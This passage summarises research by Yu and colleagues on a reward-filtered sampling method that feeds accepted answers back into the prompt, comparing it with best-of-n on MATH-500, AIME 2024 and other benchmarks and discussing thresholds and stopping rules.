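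Yu and colleagues prove that the method has an advantage over best-of-n on hard problems. On easier ones, best-of-n finds a solution before the sampler has collected enough good examples, so the method's guarantee is no better than best-of-n's. The proof assumes that high scores reliably identify the best style. If they don't, feeding wrong answers back into the prompt can amplify the reward model's errors.

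The experimenters compared filtering with best-of-n on five mathematics and science benchmarks, using two small Qwen3 models and the same number of samples for each method. Filtering was consistently more accurate. Its lead lasted or grew with larger budgets on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, but best-of-n gradually caught up on the other three. Filtering also stayed ahead when both methods ran for the same computation time. On MATH-500, adding every previous answer to the prompt, good or bad, did slightly worse than best-of-n on easier problems and better on the hardest ones.

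The threshold matters, but it does not need to be exact. On MATH-500, thresholds of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 let in too many poor answers and 0.99 rejected too many good ones. With a weaker reward model that judged only complete solutions, accuracy fell slightly at the largest budgets, and Yu and colleagues suspect overoptimization is the cause.

The method has no stopping rule. With 128 samples and a threshold of 0.97, 383 of the 500 MATH problems ended with three accepted answers in the prompt. A satisficing rule with the same threshold would have stopped at the first. Continuing makes sense if accepted answers are often wrong in ways that a later attempt could correct. If they rarely are, a developer could save most of those samples by stopping at the first accepted answer and using the feedback only on problems where the accepted answers are near misses.
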